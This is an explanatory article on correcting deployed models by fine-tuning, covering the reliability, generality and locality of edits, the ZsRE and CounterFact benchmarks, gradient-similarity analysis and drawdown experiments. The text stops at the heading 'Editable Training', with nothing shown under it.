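# Fixing a deployed model's mistakes by fine-tuning on corrected examples

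## What are the options for correcting a deployed model, and what counts as a clean fix?

Model correction means fixing wrong answers in a machine-learning model that people already use. Researchers mostly call it model editing, or knowledge editing when the errors are factual. The model may be an image classifier, which labels pictures, or a language model, which continues or answers a text. Some mistakes come from flaws in training, and others appear later because the world has changed since the developers collected their data. In both cases, the developers want to correct one answer without changing the others.

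Keir Starmer left office as British prime minister on 20 July 2026, the date of the official transcript *Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister* (2026), and Andy Burnham took over the same day, according to the government's profile page *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP* (2026). A language model whose training data ends before that summer will probably still answer "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with "Keir Starmer". Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) used an earlier version of this example in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, where they edited a small question-answering model to answer "Boris Johnson" instead of "Theresa May".

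The question together with the answer it should have received, "Andy Burnham", makes a corrected example. Developers can do three different things with it.

### Retraining, fine-tuning and overruling

They can retrain, which means adding the corrected example to the original training data (or, more realistically, adding a batch of recent text that mentions Burnham's government) and training a model on the whole collection again. They can fine-tune, which means training the finished model a little further, usually on a small dataset, here perhaps only the one question and its answer. Or they can leave the model alone and add an override, which is a rule, table, memory or instruction that replaces or steers the answer. The simplest override is a table that pairs the question with "Andy Burnham", which the software checks before it calls the model.

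Retraining and fine-tuning change the model's weights, but an override does not. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a neural network combines with an input to compute an output. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model often used in editing research, has 1.5 billion of them. The model is usually written as a function $f(x,\theta)$ of an input $x$ and the weights $\theta$.

Training sets the weights by making a loss small. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. For language models it is usually $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer $y$ after the input $x$. If the model gives "Andy Burnham" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; at a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.1. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly.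 A gradient step moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y,\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Training from scratch starts with random weights and repeats this step over the whole dataset. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so they can restart from them later. Fine-tuning uses the same step but starts from the finished weights and uses far fewer examples.

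In the prime minister example, the loss contains only that question and its answer. But the step changes weights that the model also uses for every other question, and no term in the formula refers to those other questions.

In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) described the problem roughly as patching a mistake on one sample without affecting the model's behavior on others. They criticized two common workarounds, including retraining on a dataset that contains the correction, which is expensive because training has to start from scratch. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, also call retraining a large language model often prohibitively expensive. They consider fine-tuning more practical but say it frequently erases earlier knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

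The other workaround, a lookup table, only covers the inputs someone has put in it. A table with an entry for "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" may have none for "Who is the UK PM?", so a user who asks the second question still gets the old answer, Keir Starmer. Similarly, Sinitsin and colleagues pointed out that a table entry for an image does not carry over to a different view of the same object. If a car's camera misreads a pedestrian, an entry for that frame will not cover the next one.

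Their own starting point was fine-tuning with a stopping rule. Let $y_{\text{ref}}$ be the answer the developers want, and define

$$l_e(\theta) = \max_{y_i}\log p(y_i\mid x,\theta) - \log p(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x,\theta)$$

This quantity is zero exactly when the wanted answer is the model's most probable one, and positive otherwise. The editor takes gradient steps until $l_e$ reaches zero or a fixed budget of steps runs out. It therefore stops as soon as "Andy Burnham" overtakes "Keir Starmer" and every other candidate, and does not push the probability any higher than that. (Most of the paper then concerns a way of training the model beforehand so that these few steps do less harm.)

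### Reliability, generality and locality

Sinitsin and colleagues set three requirements for such an editor. It must be reliable, meaning that it corrects the mistake. It must be local, meaning that it has little effect on other inputs, which they measured by the share of predictions that changed on a control set. It must also be efficient in time and memory.

Oddly, the lookup table that they had just rejected meets all three. It fixes the listed question every time, leaves every other answer as it was, and costs almost nothing. What it lacks is a property missing from their list, though present in their argument: the correction should reach other wordings and other views. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, checked whether paraphrases of an edited question changed along with it, and in the following year Mitchell and colleagues put generality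 next to reliability and locality in their definition of a good edit. The three terms have stayed in use since:

- Reliability is how often the model gives the corrected answer on the corrected inputs themselves.
- Generality is how often the corrected answer also appears on inputs that mean or show the same thing.
- Locality is how far answers that should not change stay as they were.

Reliability, generality and locality are each of little use without the other two. The table is perfectly reliable and local, but it doesn't generalize beyond the corrected examples. A model that answers "Andy Burnham" to every question is perfectly reliable and general, but it also gets unrelated questions wrong, so it isn't local.

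Locality is the least consistently defined of the three in practice, because researchers disagree on what to compare the new answer with. Sinitsin and colleagues compared it with the old model's answer. Mitchell and colleagues also used the old model, but measured the change in the probabilities of all possible answers, which detects shifts too small to alter the top answer. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) compares the new answer with the true one. The choice matters when the old model was poor, because replacing one wrong answer with another counts as damage only in comparisons with the old model. For a company with a product in use, the harmful changes are on questions that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, a narrower set than either comparison counts.

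Many papers also measure general capability, which is the model's score on broad tests unrelated to the correction, such as mathematics or translation. *SCAN* (2026), which proposes a method for making many edits in succession, lists this measurement with the other three as "general ability" and gives MMLU as an example. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and professional subjects.

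### Which answers should change

The definitions sort all possible inputs into four groups.

| Group | Example | After the correction | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected input | "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" | Changes to Andy Burnham | Reliability |
| Equivalents | "Who is the UK PM?" | Change to Andy Burnham | Generality |
| Neighbors | "Who was the UK's prime minister in 2025?"; "Who is the prime minister of Canada?" | Stay as they were | Locality |
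| Unrelated inputs | "At what temperature does water boil?" | Stay as they were | Locality |

A neighbor is an input that resembles the corrected one but needs a different answer. The question about 2025 is a difficult neighbor because the old answer, though now out of date, is still right for that year. The same categories apply to images. If a classifier labels a photo of a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the same sign from another angle is an equivalent, a red no-entry sign is a neighbor, and a dog is unrelated.

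The grouping follows *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which defines an edit's scope as all inputs whose true answer the edit affects. The paper focuses especially on inputs that are just outside the scope but look as if they belong inside it. For example, one edit changes the class of ship a model assigns to the USS Lawrence, and the hard test is the same question about the USS Sumner.

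Some inputs inside the scope fit the table badly because their answers have to change, but not to "Andy Burnham". "True or false: Keir Starmer is the UK's prime minister" should now get "false", and "Which constituency does the UK's prime minister represent?" should get "Makerfield", Burnham's seat since June 2026. *MQuAKE* (2023), which introduced a test set of questions that chain several facts together, argues that an edit succeeds only if such consequences change too. This is stricter than generality as most papers measure it, but it is fair because users often ask such questions. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) asked models that had passed the ordinary tests after an edit to judge a plain statement of the new fact as true or false. Success rates fell sharply for every editing method. The models had perhaps learned little more than to produce certain words after certain others.

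By these criteria, a clean fix changes the model's answers to the corrected input and its equivalents, preserves its correct answers to similar but non-equivalent inputs and to unrelated ones, and does not reduce the model's general capabilities.

### Why steady scores on unrelated inputs prove little

Researchers often measure locality on unrelated inputs alone, because any random question can serve as one. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, defined their locality input as a random sample and illustrated it with "What team does Messi play for?"

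Suppose that after fine-tuning on the Burnham example, the model answers "Andy Burnham" to any question containing the words "prime minister". The developers test it on 1,000 random questions, three of which are about prime ministers. The score falls by at most 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for noise. But every user who asks who the prime minister of Canada is, or who was prime minister of Britain in 2025, gets a wrong answer. The drop is small because the score averages over everything people might ask, while the damage is limited to questions similar to the correction.

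*Fast Model Editing at Scale* includes a small example of an edit affecting a related answer. After an edit taught a model that Andrés Manuel López Obrador was president of Mexico, the model also named him when asked who the country's vice president was. Mexico has had no vice president since 1917, and the unedited model had given another name, so the edit replaced one wrong answer with another. The new answer plainly came from the correction, and testing the model with an unrelated question, such as one about football, would not have revealed this side effect.

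*Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) compares methods more systematically. It measures locality in edited versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open language model with eight billion weights, using both MMLU questions and questions written to test locality. On MMLU, most methods scored about the same as the unedited model and the worst lost only 1.17%, so those results alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer one method to another. The differences between methods were much clearer on the questions written to test locality.

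### ZsRE and CounterFact

Most of the evidence on language models comes from two test sets. *Editing Knowledge Representation of Language Model via Rephrased Prefix Prompts* (2024) says that researchers had tried almost every editing method on both, and *MetaKE* (2026) still describes them as its benchmarks. Each record contains an edit to train in, at least one paraphrase prompt to test generality, and at least one prompt to test locality. The records below come from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced CounterFact.

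| | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" → 1958 | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" → Glasgow (in truth Ankara) |
| Paraphrase prompt | "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?" | "Gazi University is headquartered in" |
| Locality prompt | "When did the wave hill walk off end" | "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" |

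ZsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, was first used for extracting facts from text. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017) used questions written by crowd workers, about ten for each type of fact, such as where a person studied. De Cao and colleagues adopted the questions for editing. Later work added the locality prompt, a question drawn at random, so ZsRE tests unrelated inputs and hardly ever neighbors. Meng and colleagues say its locality score is not a sensitive measure of damage.

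ZsRE results also depend on which version of the dataset is used and how answers are scored. In the version that Meng and colleagues used, the target answers are true, and the unedited GPT-2 XL already scored 22.2% on them, so some of the "corrections" were to answers that were already right. Other versions, including the one used in *Retrieval-augmented Multilingual Knowledge Editing* (2023), pair the question with a false alternative answer. Models often don't phrase an answer in exactly the expected form, so strict matching puts locality close to zero. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* therefore scores answers token by token (a token is a word or part of one).

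CounterFact has 21,919 records, each with two paraphrase prompts and ten locality prompts, and its locality prompts are true neighbors. To find them, Meng and colleagues searched the database Wikidata for other subjects that share the old, correct answer: if the edit moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, the neighbors are other institutions with headquarters in Ankara. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) gives another instance. An edit changes the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, and a neighbor prompt then checks the native language of Montesquieu. Meng and colleagues chose such subjects because a model represents them internally in similar ways, which makes them the likeliest to change by accident. (They call these "neighborhood prompts". Mitchell and colleagues, confusingly, use "equivalence neighborhood" for paraphrases.)

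The two sets can give very different results for the same method. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL on each new fact, accuracy on ZsRE's unrelated questions fell from 24.2% to 23.2%, which on its own would have looked like a clean fix. On CounterFact's neighbors, the share of prompts on which the model preferred the true answer fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. The edits also differ between the sets, so the choice of locality prompts doesn't account for the whole gap. CounterFact's false facts may well require larger weight changes than ZsRE's true ones.

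CounterFact's scoring is also lenient, because it compares the probabilities of only two answers. An edit counts as successful if the model now gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara", and a neighbor counts as preserved if "Ankara" is still more probable than "Glasgow". A model could pass both tests even if it now gave "Istanbul" the highest probability in both cases.

Every CounterFact edit is deliberately false. Earlier tests had often used answers that the model already rated as likely, which made editing look easier than it was, so Meng and colleagues wanted answers that the model rated as unlikely. CounterFact tests whether the model gives the new answer, also gives it when the prompt is paraphrased, and does not give it for neighboring subjects. It cannot show that a model has become more accurate, because every successful edit makes the model less accurate. How well the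 results carry over to true corrections probably depends on the mistake. For a model trained before July 2026, "Andy Burnham is prime minister" contradicts the training text about as flatly as the claim that a Turkish university is in Glasgow, so CounterFact is a reasonable stand-in for correcting facts that have gone out of date. If a model answers most wordings of a question correctly but gets one wrong, the correction is consistent with what the model has already learned, and CounterFact may make the repair look harder than it is.

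## Why does training on one example change the answers to others?

The model uses the same weights to answer every question, so a gradient step on the Burnham question can change other answers too. How much each answer changes depends largely on how similar its question is to the corrected one. The weights determine that similarity, which doesn't always match a person's judgment. Even a model with only two weights has this problem, and its arithmetic is easy to check by hand.

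### A model with two weights

Suppose every input is a pair of numbers and the model has weights $w=(1,-2)$. Its score for an input $x$ is $w\cdot x=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and a positive score means "yes". The input $a=(1,1)$ scores $1-2=-1$, so the model answers "no", but the right answer is "yes".

To raise a score, a gradient step moves the weights in the direction that raises it fastest. Here that direction is the input, because increasing $w_1$ by some amount raises the score by $x_1$ times that amount. With a suitable learning rate, one step adds $a$ to $w$. The new weights are $(2,-1)$, and $a$ now scores $+1$.

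| Input | Right answer | Score with $(1,-2)$ | Score with $(2,-1)$ | Score with $(-7,8)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake $a=(1,1)$ | yes | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase $(0.9,1.1)$ | yes | −1.3 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Neighbor $b=(1,0.8)$ | no | −0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Unrelated $(1,-1)$ | yes | 3 | 3 | −15 |

The step changes the score of any input $x$ by $a\cdot x$. The paraphrase's score rises by 2, from −1.3 to 0.7, so its answer is now right. The neighbor's score rises by 1.8, from −0.6 to 1.2, so its answer is now wrong. Both scores rise because the two inputs point in nearly the same direction as $a$. The unrelated input is at a right angle to $a$, so its score stays at 3, and checking it would not reveal the damage to the neighbor.

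To move $a$ to $+1$ and hold $b$ at −0.6, the developers would need $w_1+w_2=1$ and $w_1+0.8w_2=-0.6$. Subtracting the equations gives $0.2w_2=1.6$, so the weights must be $(-7,8)$. The paraphrase is still right, at 2.5, but the unrelated input falls from 3 to −15. The weights also have to move about nine times as far as before, because $a$ and $b$ are so alike that only a large change in the weights can separate them.

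No choice of the two weights gets all three answers right. The neighbor equals 0.9 times $a$ plus 0.1 times the unrelated input, so its score is always the same mixture of their scores. If both of those scores are positive, as they should be, the neighbor's score is positive too, which is wrong.

### The one-step formula

A neural network's scores depend on its weights in a complicated way, but when the weights change by a small enough step, the scores change roughly in proportion to that step. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) uses this approximation to analyze how training on one example changes the predictions on others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives the full derivation.

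A network first computes one score, or logit, for each possible answer. It then turns the scores $z_k$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Suppose the model takes one gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ on an input $x$ whose right answer is $y$. At another input $x'$, the logarithms of the probabilities change by

$$\Delta\log p(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\alpha\;A(x')\;K(x',x)\;G(x,y)$$

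The left side has one entry for each possible answer. On the right, the learning rate multiplies three factors.

- $G(x,y)$ is the error on the trained example. It is the model's probabilities at $x$ minus the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest. If the model gives "Andy Burnham" 0.01 and "Keir Starmer" 0.95, their entries are −0.99 and 0.95, and the minus sign in the formula turns these into a push up for Burnham and a push down for Starmer. Once Burnham has reached 0.9, his entry is only −0.1, so a further step moves other answers much less.
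- $K(x',x)$ is the gradient similarity of the two inputs. It takes the rates at which the scores at $x'$ change with each weight and multiplies them by the corresponding rates at $x$, just as $a\cdot x$ did in the small model. If both inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, the scores at $x'$ move along with those at $x$. If they depend on different weights, or if the agreements and disagreements cancel, the scores at $x'$ barely move.
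- $A(x')$ depends only on the model's current prediction at $x'$. It subtracts the average score change, weighted by the current probabilities, from the change in each score. Suppose a step raises Burnham's score at $x'$ by 0.1 and leaves the other scores alone. If the model gave him a probability of 1% there, the logarithm of that probability rises by 0.099. If it already gave him 99%, the rise is only 0.001.

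The two-weight example tracked scores instead of probabilities, so it had no need of $A$.

The formula's error shrinks roughly with the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts the error to about a quarter. The formula is harder to apply to language models because an answer usually has several tokens and the model makes a separate prediction for each. For this reason, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses only the first token when it applies the formula to how training on one prompt affects another.

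### What counts as similar

Ren illustrates gradient similarity with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After one deliberately large training step on a picture of a 4, a classifier also gave the label "4" a higher probability for a picture of a 9. Its predictions for a picture of a 0 hardly changed. The 9 was affected because it looks like the 4, which makes it a neighbor in the sense of the previous section. Ren also found that, after an unsettled start to a long training run, the similarities kept changing in size, but the ranking of which digits affected each other most stayed fairly stable.

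For language models, *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reduces gradient similarity to a single number for each pair of facts:

$$\text{GradSim}=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_1\mid q_1),\,\nabla_\theta P(a_2\mid q_2)\big)$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are questions and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their answers. The cosine is the dot product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths, so it runs from −1 to 1. The paper uses it to predict whether an edit will also change the model's answers about facts that depend on the edited one. For example, if an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship, the language he speaks may have to change too. Spread is desirable in such cases, but the cosine doesn't distinguish facts that should change from related facts that shouldn't. It also ignores the size of the gradients, so the answers in two pairs with the same cosine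 can shift by different amounts.

Computing GradSim takes a forward and a backward pass through the model for each fact. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) compares it with a score based on the model's internal representations, which takes less computation because it needs only forward passes. Over 1,000 samples, facts with higher scores changed more after an edit, whichever model or editing method the researchers used. The changes were small until the score passed a threshold, then grew sharply.

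The similarities often match a person's judgment, as with the 4 and the 9, but not always. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024; a different Ren) corrected FLAN-T5, a language model trained on many kinds of task, on a quiz question that asked which of four items was not a type of research useful for evaluation. After the correction, the model got an apparently unrelated question wrong. It had correctly judged "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" to be duplicates, but now it answered "not duplicates". A developer choosing neighbors by reading the questions would be unlikely to think of testing that pair.

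### Why more weights help, and why they may not

With a third weight, the small model can keep the correction and still give its original output for the neighbor $b$. Suppose each input has a third number, which is 1 for $b$ and 0 for the others, and the third weight starts at 0. After the correction, the weights are $(2,-1,0)$. Changing the third weight to −1.8 brings $b$ back to −0.6, while $a$ stays at 1, the paraphrase at 0.7 and the unrelated input at 3.

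More generally, if no input's gradient is a linear combination of the others' gradients, developers can choose a small change for each input's score, and some small change to the weights will produce them all. With two weights, at most two inputs can meet this condition, but in a model with billions of weights, a very large number can in principle.

But fine-tuning on $a$ alone does not produce the clean fix. Because the third number in $a$ is 0, the step leaves the third weight at 0, and $b$ still ends at 1.2. The extra weight helps only if the training also includes $b$ or a substitute for it. Developers can include some neighbors, but they can't list everything users might ask.

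Protecting a close neighbor also takes a larger weight change, which can damage the outputs for other inputs. If the third number in $b$ were 0.1 instead of 1, the third weight would have to go to −18, and the output for an input whose third number was 1 would then drop by 18. This is the same kind of damage as the fall from 3 to −15, but it affects an input that nobody was checking. A larger model probably has more differences between inputs to work with, but nothing ensures that those differences are big enough or that training uses them.

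### How the loss reshuffles other answers

So far the side effects have been on other inputs. The usual loss can also rearrange the answers at the corrected input itself. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, trace this to the formula for cross-entropy, which is the name of the loss $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ from the previous section. Written with scores, it is

$$-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

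The loss falls when the score of the right answer rises or when the scores of other answers fall. Any combination of scores that gives the right answer the same probability gives the same loss. Suppose a model starts with the probabilities in the first column below.

| Answer | Before | After, proportions kept | After, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Burnham | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Keir Starmer | 0.90 | 0.091 | 0.01 |
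| Rishi Sunak | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| Boris Johnson | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

Both outcomes have a loss of about 0.1, and a user who asks the corrected question will usually see "Andy Burnham" in either case. In the last column, though, Sunak now has a higher probability than Starmer. If some of that shift carries over to "Who was the UK's prime minister in 2025?", the model could start answering that question incorrectly.

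The gradient itself causes some of the change. The error factor $G$ lowers each wrong answer's score in proportion to its probability, so Starmer's score falls much more than Sunak's and the gap between them shrinks. Cross-entropy loss also keeps falling as the right answer's probability rises toward 1, so training continues to change the model even after that answer is the most probable. The stopping rule of Sinitsin and colleagues avoids this further damage by ending training at that point.

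Such changes can do harm by flipping the answer to another question. Whether this happens depends on the size of the shift and how narrow the answer's lead was. In the scores that Jin and Ren recorded, the correction lowered "not" by 3.38 and "duplicates" by 3.78 on the quiz question, but both words had almost no probability there, so the quiz answer was unaffected. On the weight-loss question, the same two scores fell by only 0.26 and 0.40, roughly a tenth as much, but this was enough to turn a 0.07 lead for "duplicates" over "not" into a 0.07 deficit.

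Jeong and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 CounterFact edits and measured how far the probabilities of the non-target answers drifted. They removed the target answer, rescaled the remaining probabilities, and compared them with the original model's using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. With LocFT-BF, a method that fine-tunes one weight matrix using cross-entropy, the divergence on the edited prompts was about 9. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the answers that were most likely under the original model had become thousands of times less likely relative to the other non-target answers. A loss that penalizes this drift reduced the divergence to 0.15, so most of the drift was not needed for the edits to succeed. These figures are for thousands of edits together, and one correction would presumably cause much less drift.

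### How well the linear picture holds

The formula describes one small step, but a correction often takes several, and the gradients change as the weights move. If they changed a lot, similarities measured before training would be a poor guide to the result. $K$ is called the neural tangent kernel, and in an idealized network of infinite width it stays constant throughout training. Real language models have finite width and start from already trained weights, so researchers have to check how much $K$ changes.

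*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) sets two conditions for the linear picture. Each step must change the outputs by nearly the amount that the gradients predict, and the gradients must stay close to their values before training. In experiments on 14 language tasks, fine-tuning often, but not always, behaved this way when the task was phrased as filling in a blank, for example by adding "It was great" or "It was terrible" to a review. The phrasing mattered a great deal. Factual corrections are probably among the easier cases, since they involve continuing a text, which a language model already does.

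The right measure of similarity also depends on the training algorithm. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Early in training, Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each gradient entry. Malladi and colleagues therefore replaced the dot product of two gradients with the dot product of one gradient and the signs of the other. This measure is not symmetric, so training on a question about Burnham could affect the answer to one about Starmer more than training on the Starmer question would affect the answer about Burnham.

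More recent work on larger models is fairly encouraging. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tracked the matrix of gradient similarities while fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The matrix changed in magnitude but kept almost the same direction, with a cosine above 0.99 between its starting and later values. They then used the starting similarities to choose general training data for medical, financial, legal and psychological tasks. This raised Llama's average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 for training on the specialized data alone. Part of the gain came from having more data, since adding random general examples also helped.

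A cosine of 0.99 still allows a remainder about 14% as large as the whole matrix, since $\sqrt{1-0.99^2}\approx0.14$. If that remainder were concentrated on a few pairs of inputs, such as a correction and its closest neighbors, the starting similarities could be badly wrong for those pairs. Wang and colleagues studied training on thousands of examples, where such errors would tend to average out.

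Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, argue that developers can keep fine-tuning close to linear, although it is not automatically so. They add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, which grows as the weights $\theta$ move away from their starting values $\theta_0$, and prove limits on how far the fine-tuned model can then differ from its linear approximation. The proofs assume a squared-error loss and plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used cross-entropy and a variant of Adam on RoBERTa-base, which has only 125 million weights. On a test of grammatical judgment, a moderate penalty reduced the gap between the model and its linear approximation from 1.47 to 1.12, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 80%. On a test of sentiment in film reviews, a weak penalty increased the gap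 from 2.79 to 3.40, and only the strongest penalties brought it below its original level.

Over a full training run, the similarities are less dependable. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) argues that the influence of one example on another can change greatly as a model develops. An example that helps a model learn "dog" early on may later make it worse at telling a poodle from a terrier. A short fine-tuning run changes the model much less, so the formula is probably a good guide to which answers are at risk and which way they will move, but a poor way to calculate exactly where they will end up. Even a rough approximation can fail. Jin and Ren found that a simplified version of the similarity matrix predicted forgetting decently in one family of language models, BART, but failed in another, T5.

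### The Outlandish experiments

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied this spread directly by training language models on one odd text at a time. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate a dataset of 1,320 short texts called Outlandish. Each text contains one of twelve keywords for colors, places, jobs and foods, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" and "ramen". The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain facts through fantasy and falsehoods to scrambled words, so the researchers could keep the keyword fixed and vary what came before it.

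They ran a separate experiment for each text. The model trained on ordinary data in batches of eight examples, and the text replaced one example in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. They then gave the model sentence openings on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is", and compared the keyword's probability with its value before training. They measured spread as the average ratio of the new probability to the old one, which they call priming.

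After learning a text that claims people associate joy with the color vermilion, a model also used vermilion for sand, human skin and polluted water, which it described as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". These prompts are similar to the text because they also ask for a color, though a different one is correct. The effect was much weaker, but still present, on prompts about other themes, such as countries or jobs. This fits the idea that training on one input also changes the answers to similar inputs.

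Sun and colleagues then looked for a way to predict the spread before training. Of eight measurements, including the text's length and the model's loss on it, the best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in its context. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 tended to spread, while more probable ones spread very little. The pattern held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models, all small by current standards. Three presentations of a text were enough to produce the pattern, even when they were 20 training steps apart. When the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, the link between the keyword's probability and its spread was much weaker.

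The error factor in the one-step formula explains only part of this. It is larger for a surprising keyword than for an expected one, but it rises only from 0.99 to 0.9999 when the keyword's probability falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The model has more to learn when the keyword is rarer, so the weight changes may add up to more. Sun and colleagues tested this by checking whether the spread grew in step with the learning of the text during the first five training steps. It did in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and they say they do not yet understand the mechanism.

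The finding is discouraging for corrections, because a model that needs correcting often gives the right answer a very low probability. An out-of-date model probably does this with "Andy Burnham". If the right answer was already the model's close second choice, the correction should change other answers less.

Sun and colleagues found two remedies. One, which they call a stepping-stone strategy, is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising. For example, instead of simply stating that ripe bananas are vermilion, the new text describes a bright red-orange color before naming it. For each keyword, they rewrote the four texts that had spread most, 48 in all. The median spread fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Shuffled paraphrases and added consequences of the claim helped less, so the benefit didn't come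 just from having more text. A similar rewrite of the Burnham correction might mention his years as mayor of Greater Manchester before giving his name.

The other remedy is to undo the largest 8% of the weight changes after training on a text. In PaLM-2, this reduced the median spread by 96%, while the model largely retained the text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. Results were similar in Gemma and Llama. Undoing only the top 4% had a mild effect.

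Sun and colleagues found this by accident while testing whether the largest changes would be enough on their own. Keeping only the top 15% preserved both the learned text and its spread into other answers. Keeping the next 15% instead reduced the spread, though these smaller changes were apparently still enough to store the text. They have no explanation for this.

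## How much does one correction disturb the rest of the model?

The one-step formula predicts which answers a correction will shift, but only an experiment can show how many of them change. Sinitsin and colleagues ran the experiment that later work builds on, editing an image classifier on one image at a time and counting its errors on a full test set after each edit. The average change in error rate per edit ranged from under 1 percentage point to almost 23, depending on the optimizer, the layers they trained and how they had prepared the model beforehand.

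### A thousand separate edits

The first experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds, ships and trucks. The classifier, a standard image network called ResNet-18, got 6.3% of the 10,000 test images wrong. For each of 1,000 edits, Sinitsin and colleagues took one test image, drew one of the ten labels at random, and trained the network to give that label, stopping when it did or after ten steps. After each edit, they measured the new error rate and restored the original weights.

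They called their measure of damage drawdown. It is the average absolute change in test error caused by one edit:

$$\text{drawdown}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\,\text{err}(\hat\theta_i)-\text{err}(\theta)\,\big|$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the original weights, $\hat\theta_i$ the weights after edit $i$, and $N$ the number of edits. With plain gradient descent, drawdown was 3.8%, or about 380 of the 10,000 test images.

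Few of these edits were corrections, because the network already classified most of the images correctly and a random label usually taught it a mistake. About one label in ten would have matched the network's existing answer, in which case the stopping rule leaves the weights unchanged. If the average includes those edits, the rest had an average drawdown of about 4.2%.

Drawdown depended heavily on the optimizer. RMSProp, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, reduced it to 1.77%. RProp, which uses only the sign of each gradient, reached 1.99%. Adam combines RMSProp's scaling with momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next, and its drawdown was 19.4%. Sinitsin and colleagues attributed this to there being too few steps for momentum to work well. But momentum without the scaling did better than plain gradient descent, at 2.42%, so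 this can't be the whole explanation. Their text also lists Adam among the optimizers that improved on plain gradient descent, so 19.4% may be a misprint. Unrestricted tuning turned Adam's momentum off, which made it the same as RMSProp.

These are favorable figures, because the researchers tuned each optimizer for low drawdown and reported the best choice of layers. ResNet-18 has four groups of layers, which they call chains, between its first layer and its last. Training only the first chain was by far the worst choice:

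| Layers trained | Drawdown, gradient descent | Drawdown, RMSProp |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3.8% | 2.29% |
| Chain 1 | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Chain 2 | 7.7% | 1.85% |
| Chain 3 | 5.3% | 1.77% |
| Chain 4 | 4.76% | 1.99% |

The likely reason is that early layers detect simple features, such as edges and patches of color, which the network needs for every class.

Most of the damage fell on images from the edited image's original class. Relabeling one ship as a truck mainly makes the model worse at classifying other ships, as gradient similarity would predict. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so if a drawdown of 1.77% fell entirely on one class, that class's error rate would rise by 17.7 points.

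Language models show a similar pattern with wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two sets of prompts about facts unrelated to an edit. Top answers changed more often on prompts that shared words with the edit than on prompts that didn't, and the edited answer also appeared more often among the likely answers. However, checking only for misplaced copies of the new answer misses other changes. On locality prompts, Jeong and colleagues separated outputs that switched to the new answer from outputs that changed in any other way, and found that the first kind was common in some datasets and rare in others.

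### Editable Training

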